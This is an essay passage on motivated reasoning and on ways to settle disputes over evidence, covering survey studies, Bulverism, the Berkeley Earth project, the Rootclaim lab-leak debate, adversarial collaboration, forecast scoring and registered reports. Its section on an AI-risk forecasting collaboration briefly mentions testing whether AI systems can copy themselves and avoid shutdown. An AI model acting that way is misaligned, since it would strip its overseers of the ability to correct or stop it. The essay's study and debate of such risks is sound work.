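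We can't tell from the payment what the unpaid participants were doing. Some may have known the right answer and given a wrong one to cheer for their party. Others may not have known it, and may have searched their memories for whatever made their side look good until the money gave them a reason to search more fairly. Only the second group was engaged in motivated reasoning. Bullock and Lenz add that an honest guess can also look partisan. A Republican who thinks Republican presidents usually manage the economy well may guess that inflation fell under Ronald Reagan because she has nothing else to go on.

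People sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair asked 10,614 Americans and Israelis to sort statements into facts and opinions. Political opponents sorted them differently, because people tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it. When people could first say whether they agreed, the two sides' answers moved closer together. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. People did not become more accurate, though, because some had hidden what they knew while others had been right only by accident.

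Some researchers took such results as good news, because a partisan who knowingly gives a false answer in a survey can still act on the truth when she votes. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) disputes this and considers the evidence of insincere answers limited. Dolan (2025) reported a study by Graham suggesting that Democrats and Republicans may sincerely have disagreed about the economy after Trump's return to the presidency. How much partisans mean what they say probably varies by subject, so Ben would have to find out what Ana believes before accusing her of believing it for bad reasons.

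### Thinking it right to be biased

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Bennet thinks well of a new neighbour whom her sister Elizabeth distrusts, though both sisters know the same things about the neighbour. Elizabeth accuses Jane of wanting to think everyone respectable. If Jane thinks people ought to give a neighbour the benefit of the doubt, she can agree with the accusation and see no reason to change her mind. Cusimano and Lombrozo use this example in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*.

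Across three studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people accept moral reasons for holding beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the police suspect a woman's friend of theft. People may think she needs less evidence than a stranger would to believe him innocent, and more to believe him guilty. Sometimes they treat loyalty itself as a reason to believe him innocent, even when they accept that the evidence points to his guilt. Yet in a survey the paper cites, 78% of people agreed with statements such as one about the importance of justifying their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. Many people apparently hold this standard in general but make exceptions.

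Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, asked people which goals should guide their factual beliefs. Many approved of social or emotional goals as well as accuracy, and they found moral goals especially acceptable. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias in his experiments. This counts against the view that motivated reasoners must hide their bias from themselves. But in two further experiments, even people committed to evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it served a moral cause.

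Ana may also think that a measure that might save children's lives deserves the benefit of the doubt. Ben could reply that this is a reason to keep the cameras running until the evidence is clearer, but doesn't make them any more likely to work. I think he would be right, but he would be arguing about what people ought to believe rather than about crashes.

### Why a motive doesn't show that a belief is false

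Even if Ben proves that a wish raised Ana's confidence, he still hasn't shown that cameras don't work. Judging a claim true or false by how someone came to believe it is the **genetic fallacy**. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists established by experiment that benzene does have a ring structure.

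In an essay published in the 1940s, C. S. Lewis used the name **Bulverism** for a related habit, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight on to explaining what led them to the error. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and Bulver realised that he never needed to refute anybody.

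Lewis argues that someone who suspects a man's belief in his large bank balance is wishful thinking has to check the figures. If they add up, the man's psychology is irrelevant, and if they don't, it may help to explain how he went wrong. Lewis saw Bulverism on both sides of politics, with people dismissing capitalists' economics because they knew why capitalists favoured capitalism, and communists' economics for the same kind of reason. Similarly, Ben can say that Ana trusts cameras because she campaigned for them, and Ana can say that he distrusts them because he paid two fines, but neither remark helps to establish the number of crashes.

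A person's motives do matter when others are relying on her word. Suppose a neighbour was 50% sure that cameras work, and went up to 67% because Ana, who seemed well informed, said they do. If he learns that Ana would have said so whatever she had read, he should go back to 50% but no lower, because her claim is then not evidence either way. He can also read her dozen studies himself, though he should ask whether she left any out.

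### Can a true belief still be unjustified?

Proving that Ana's reasoning was motivated might still discredit her belief, even if cameras work. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, argue that motivated reasoning can leave a belief unjustified even when it is true and the believer has good evidence for it. They imagine Tim, a student who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. He grows up in a household that respects climate science, so he believes, correctly, that human activity is warming the planet. Another student with the same habit, raised in a household that scorns climate science, denies that humans are warming the planet. In Carter and McKenna's view, even Tim's belief is unjustified, since he accepts the good reasons he has heard only because his circle approves of them.

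Tim may be deferring to authorities, but Carter and McKenna argue that whether this is sensible depends on why he trusts them. It is sensible to trust people because they probably know the answer, but not because they share one's values, at least on factual questions. In a survey by Kahan and colleagues, 78% of people on the American left knew that most scientists agree that temperatures are rising, compared with 19% on the right. But only 20% on the left thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely, compared with 37% on the right, although a report for the US National Academy of Sciences had described a scientific consensus that it can. People who follow their own side can therefore be right on one subject and wrong on another.

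Someone might also object that Tim, unlike a juror who convicts out of prejudice, bases his belief on good reasons. Carter and McKenna reply with Rae, who irrationally thinks that only French mapmakers are reliable. She finds three pieces of evidence for a geographical claim in an Italian's work and ignores them. Later that day she finds the same evidence in a Frenchman's work and accepts the claim. Her reasons are good, but she accepts them for the wrong reason, and so does Tim.

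Rae's case is convincing because we see her reject the same evidence when it comes from a different source, but it doesn't cover every motivated belief. As Kelly argued about Nozick, a wish does no harm if it leads someone to a real flaw. If Ana's campaign only made her curious enough to find her dozen studies, and she would have believed them whatever they had found, Carter and McKenna's argument gives Ben no grounds to object. The argument does apply if she would have rejected the same studies for finding no reduction.

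Philosophers also disagree about what a person should do when she learns that something irrelevant has influenced her belief. Katia Vavova argues that she must revise her confidence only to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Carter and McKenna say they are asking a different question, whether the belief was justified in the first place, and the answer doesn't depend on whether she ever discovers the influence. Both views can be right about Ana, whose confidence may be poorly founded even though learning of her campaign's influence gives her little reason to think that cameras are useless.

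Carla could correct for her wish exactly if she learned how strong it was, but real people don't know how much their wishes distort their judgment. Carter and McKenna's last example is Diane, who accepts good climate science because it seems well supported and then reads the research on motivated reasoning. She can't tell by introspection whether politics swayed her. Carter and McKenna don't claim that Diane's belief is unjustified, but they note that some influential theories of justification may imply that it is. If so, Ben is no better off than Ana once he has read the same research. Carter and McKenna conclude that people should be much less confident in their political beliefs.

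### Dismissing opponents as biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks when people may set aside others' disagreement because they think those others are biased. If Ben and Ana disagree, Ben can't dismiss her opinion just because he finds that she is biased. He needs grounds for thinking that she is more biased than he is, because otherwise he should discount his own opinion as heavily as hers. His impression that he is the fairer of the two is almost no evidence, because people tend to see less bias in themselves than in others (the "bias blind spot"), and Ana has the same impression of herself. Ballantyne concludes that people are justified in dismissing opponents as biased less often than they think.

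This seems right about most quarrels between private people, but it is less of an obstacle when the grounds lie outside the accuser's mind. Someone who discounts a tobacco company's scientist in favour of one whom no company pays is relying on a difference anyone can check. Ben might claim such a difference between Ana's campaign and his fines, but it is unclear which of these biases a person more.

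### Warning people instead of accusing them

People may take a reminder about bias better if it doesn't come from an opponent. The political scientist Diogo Ferrari describes an experiment with such a reminder in the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?* He asked 798 American adults about eight policies, including health care, the minimum wage and some obscure budget reforms, and told some of them which party supported each one. Some also read a short warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters would reject on reflection, and that relying too heavily on endorsements can mislead them.

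Among Republicans, the warning reduced the effect of hearing that their party supported a policy by 13.8 percentage points. The reduction among Democrats was 6 points, with weaker statistical support, and in some conditions the warning made no significant difference. People who read the warning were also less confident that they could tell what a policy was about from who endorsed it.

Ferrari's warning differed from Ben's accusation in ways that might matter. Ferrari singled nobody out, took no side on the policies and asked people only to think again. The experiment can't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show that people who followed their party less judged the policies better, because an endorsement can itself be evidence about a policy.

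## Which procedures help to judge a dispute over evidence?

People in real disputes have sometimes committed themselves in advance, as Ana and Ben did when they agreed on how reliable the county's study was. Some promised to accept a result or bet money on a verdict from judges, and others designed a study with their opponents or made forecasts that others could score. The losing side rarely changed its mind, but both sides had put their opinions on record, so anyone could compare them with what they said afterwards.

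### Promising to accept the result

In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), the physicist Richard Muller explains that problems he had found in earlier studies once made him doubt that the world was warming at all. He set up the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to reanalyse the records. According to Common Dreams (2012), the project received $150,000 from a foundation of the conservative industrialist Charles Koch.

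Climate sceptics therefore had some reason to trust the project. One of them, Anthony Watts, runs the blog Watts Up With That and had long argued that badly placed weather stations distorted the temperature record. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* reports that he visited the team and helped it choose stations. In a post on 6 March 2011, quoted by The Idiot Tracker's *Quote of the Day* (2012), he praised the team's openness and promised to accept "whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong".

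In October the team announced that the earlier estimates of warming were right. Muller told Carbon Brief, in *The BEST is yet to come*, that even poor stations recorded changes in temperature accurately. Watts did not accept the result.

One of his reasons was that sceptics had never denied the warming and had disputed only its size and cause. He did not invent this afterwards, since Grist quotes him making the same point before the final result. The project had not yet studied causes, but it had measured the size of the warming, and he had said it would get closer to the truth about that. He also objected that the project's comparison of stations used mismatched time periods, which anyone could check by repeating the comparison over another period.

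Watts's main complaint was that Muller's team had publicised its findings before peer review. He knew that people would hold him to his promise, but said he had made it "when I expected them to do science per the scientific process", according to the National Association of Scholars' *Independent Scientists Publish Pre-Peer Review Findings*. It is fair to give an unreviewed paper less weight. Watts should have dropped this objection once a journal published the team's papers, but he went on arguing that poor stations exaggerate the warming. dana1981 (2012), a blogger on the opposite side, accused him of a double standard for dismissing Muller's work as unreviewed while offering his own unreviewed opinions.

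Some loss of trust in the team would have been reasonable. Suppose someone was 90% sure that poor stations exaggerate the warming, and 80% sure that the team was reliable. In the simple model used for the county's study, an unwelcome result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 for the claim about the stations. The result should lower his trust in the team to 44%, but also his confidence about the stations to 50%. Watts gave reasons for trusting the team less, but did not say he was any less sure of his premise.

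Muller did change his mind, though perhaps from a less firm position than the word "converted" suggests. He told KQED that a year or so earlier he would not have been willing to stand behind the result as a scientist, which sounds more like indecision than firm opposition. In 2012 he went further and concluded that humans were almost entirely the cause. Judith Curry, the climatologist on his team, thought the model behind that conclusion was too simple and was not convinced, according to the National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*.

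### A debate with $100,000 at stake

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. He bets $100,000 on its conclusions, and if events can't settle a bet, he agrees to a debate before judges. Scott Alexander described the best known of these debates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Rootclaim had concluded that the virus that causes Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, thought that it had passed to people from animals at the city's Huanan market, and bet a large part of his savings on this. Rootclaim and Miller chose as judges Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides spoke for an hour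 and a half and then took questions for three hours. In early 2024 both judges announced that Miller had won.

Both debaters and both judges put numbers on the evidence. The table gives one version of their figures, since Wilf used several. The first row shows the odds given only that a new coronavirus pandemic began in Wuhan, and the next three rows show likelihood ratios.

| | Wilf | Van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
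|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 16 to 1, lab | 12 to 1, animals | 2.6 to 1, animals | 570,000 to 1, animals |
| First known cases at the market | 1.5, animals | 1,000, animals | 2,000, animals | 4,000, animals |
| Unusual insertion in the virus's genes | 363, lab | 4, lab | 20, lab | 235, animals |
| Everything else | 2,800, lab | 10, lab | 5, animals | 530 million, animals |
| Final odds | 11 million to 1, lab | 280 to 1, animals | 1,300 to 1, animals | 3 × 10²⁰ to 1, animals |

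The insertion is a stretch of twelve genetic letters that helps the virus infect human airways. Wilf's side pointed out that the virus's known relatives lack it, and that the Wuhan institute had joined a 2018 grant proposal to add such features to viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the proposal assigned this work to an American laboratory, and that the insertion has an odd form no engineer would choose. The judges thought the insertion favoured a leak, but much less strongly than Wilf did.

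They disagreed with him most about the market. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so a leaked virus had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing among them. Wilf answered that several later outbreaks, in places that had been free of Covid, also began at seafood markets, so something about markets must make outbreaks start or come to light there. Miller replied that those markets had received contaminated frozen food. Wilf also argued that nobody should trust a figure as extreme as 1 in 10,000, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is larger than that.

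If the judges had used Wilf's figure for the market and kept the rest of their own, van Treuren would have ended at 70% for a lab leak and Stansifer at 50%. Wilf is therefore right that their numbers depended heavily on this one piece of evidence. But if Wilf had accepted van Treuren's figure for the market, his other numbers would still have given odds of 16,000 to 1 for a leak, so settling the question of the market could not have changed his answer.

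In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf explains his defeat by saying that he deliberately kept his figures moderate while Miller did not, so the judges, in effect averaging the two, leaned towards Miller. The problem is real, because a likelihood ratio that allows for human error isn't comparable with one that doesn't. But both judges explained their verdicts differently. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasons and doubted that the calculation was even appropriate. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and numerically and got the same answer.

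Miller got his enormous odds by multiplying about twenty separate improbabilities as if they were independent. Alexander criticised him for this, then apologised in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, because Miller had been answering a figure of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned in the debate.

Oddly, Wilf said the debate had not changed his mind, and Rootclaim raised its estimate of the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. Suppose Wilf had been 90% sure beforehand and thought each judge had an 80% chance of picking the true answer, the same chance Miller gave a fair judge of siding with him. Two independent verdicts against Wilf would then have a likelihood ratio of (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16, and his confidence should have fallen to 36%. If the second judge was bound to agree with the first, it should have fallen to 69%. It could reasonably have stayed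 at 90% only if he thought Miller would have won whatever the truth was. Wilf did praise Miller's knowledge of the subject, and he now prefers written debates. But he had accepted a spoken one, and he did not say beforehand how far a defeat would move him.

The debate changed its audience's views more. Alexander's estimate of the probability of a lab leak fell from about 50% to 10%. Gamblers on a prediction market first gave Wilf's side a 70% chance of winning, but moved towards Miller as the videos came out.

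The wider dispute continues. Weissman (2026) still argues that the first cases were probably not at the market, and the release of the American official Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July 2026, according to Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*

Many such contests never take place. Alexander and Wilf discussed a bet about vitamin D but could not agree on terms. Wilf and Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of Covid vaccines, spent a year failing to agree on judges. By November 2025 their stakes had reached $3.3 million, and Kirsch told his readers in *The $3.3M debate* (2025) that Wilf had failed to find a flaw in his method.

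### Opponents who design the test together

In an **adversarial collaboration**, opponents design a study together, often with a neutral referee, and publish it jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this as an alternative to trading published critiques, which he disliked. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that everyday happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and goes on rising for the rest. Each had been partly right, which probably made it easier for both to concede points.

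Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, started a programme that asks opponents to describe their disagreement in terms both accept, agree on a fair test, and publish whatever they find. They want this to become normal practice. They argue that rival camps otherwise keep running studies that suit their own theories and never have to test them in a way the other side would accept.

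It is much harder to design a joint test of a forecast about the distant future. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

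| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small shifts to arguments they heard during the project. But each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could do dangerous things such as copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

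Bayes' rule helps to explain why the figure is so low. Suppose that a "yes" would raise a sceptic's belief from 0.12% to 10%. Her present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by their probability, so she can give "yes" a chance of at most 0.12/10, or 1.2%. Any confident person, biased or not, must likewise think it unlikely that they will see an answer that would change their mind.

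The project could not show which group, if either, was biased. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader, commenting on the summary, asked whether the group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. This question reverses Alexander's test for an isolated demand for rigor, because it checks for selective leniency instead of selective strictness. The project did not run this check.

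Most of the questions these 22 people answered will not resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better. The institute's larger 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, provides evidence about similar people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

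If those were the only forecasts, they would favour the experts' judgement by a ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 4. That is modest evidence about AI in 2025 and weaker evidence about 2100. Superforecasters have since changed their views. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the institute, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups thought a major AI-driven disaster more likely than not by 2050. A disaster need not be an existential catastrophe, so the sceptics of 2023 may not have changed their minds about their original question.

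### Keeping score

Tetlock had studied failed forecasts long before this project. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) described almost 300 experts who had made predictions about world politics since the 1980s. When they were wrong, they often said that they had nearly been right, that their timing was off, that an outside shock had intervened, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to matter.

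Any of these excuses can be true. In 1995 Quebec voted against separating from Canada by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted separation was nearly right. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose predictions had failed used such arguments more than those whose predictions had come true. He had also asked some of them in advance how probable each outcome was if their own view was correct and if a rival view was correct. This fixed the likelihood ratio before anyone knew the outcome, as Ana and Ben's agreement did. Those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required.

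Scoring makes such excuses less useful. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If Ana gives 90% to an event and it happens, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.81. Someone who truly believes that an event has probability q, and reports p, expects a score of:

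q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by saying what she believes instead of exaggerating to support her side.

Scored forecasts can also catch a wish that has already shaped someone's starting beliefs, as Carla's has, which the other procedures miss. Suppose that Ana and Carla each make ten separate forecasts at 90% confidence, Ana with good grounds and Carla on evidence that supports only 50%. About nine of Ana's events should happen, and about five of Carla's. Carla has about one chance in 18 of getting eight or more right, and Ana has about one in 14 of getting seven or fewer. Ten forecasts would therefore usually tell them apart, but they would show only that Carla was overconfident, which could also result from a bad rule of thumb.

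The main obstacle is finding enough questions that will be answered soon. AI benchmarks provide them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were mostly close, although the one for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low. Far fewer such questions would test a belief about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100.

### Reviewing a study before anyone knows the result

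In experiments, hiding a study's result from evaluators reduced partisan bias. Scientific journals do something similar with **registered reports**, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if it is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions, since many registered reports repeat earlier work that somebody already doubted. But ordinary journals and their authors clearly have more freedom to leave out disappointing results.

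A reviewer who has approved a study's plan can't easily call the method worthless once the result is unwelcome, but can still say, perhaps rightly, that something went wrong during the study. The OPERA team could have registered a perfect plan and still had a loose cable. Good plans therefore include checks that would reveal such a fault whatever the main result, such as measuring a quantity whose value is already known.

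### What each procedure costs and how people escape it

| Procedure | Main cost | Disputes it suits | How a party can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to accept a result | Very little | Those that one planned study can decide | Say that the study broke a condition nobody had written down |
| Judged debate | Money, and months of work for debaters and judges | Past events that no experiment can repeat | Never agree on terms, or blame the judges or the format |
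| Adversarial collaboration | Long cooperation with an opponent | Questions that an experiment or existing data can answer | Accept only tests that don't threaten one's view |
| Scored forecasts | Years of waiting | Views that imply many dated events | Predict vaguely, or say one was nearly right |
| Registered report | Delay before the research starts | New studies whose methods can be fixed in advance | Blame a fault that the plan did not check for |

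None of the five procedures helps with disputes about what to value, or with disputes in which one side gains from keeping the argument going. A tobacco company, for example, has little reason to agree to fair terms. Refusing such terms is weak evidence of bias by itself, because Wilf and Alexander each seem to have had ordinary reasons for turning down some of the bets they were offered.

For two neighbours, an improved version of Watts's promise would be enough. Before the county's next study, Ana and Ben could write down how reliable they think it is, how confident each would be after either result, and which faults would make them throw it out. If they had made such a list before the last study and included a change in the speed limit, Ben would have had to accept Ana's discovery and could not have called it an excuse. If Ana finds a fault that neither of them foresaw, they would need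 someone who doesn't know the study's result to judge how serious it is.
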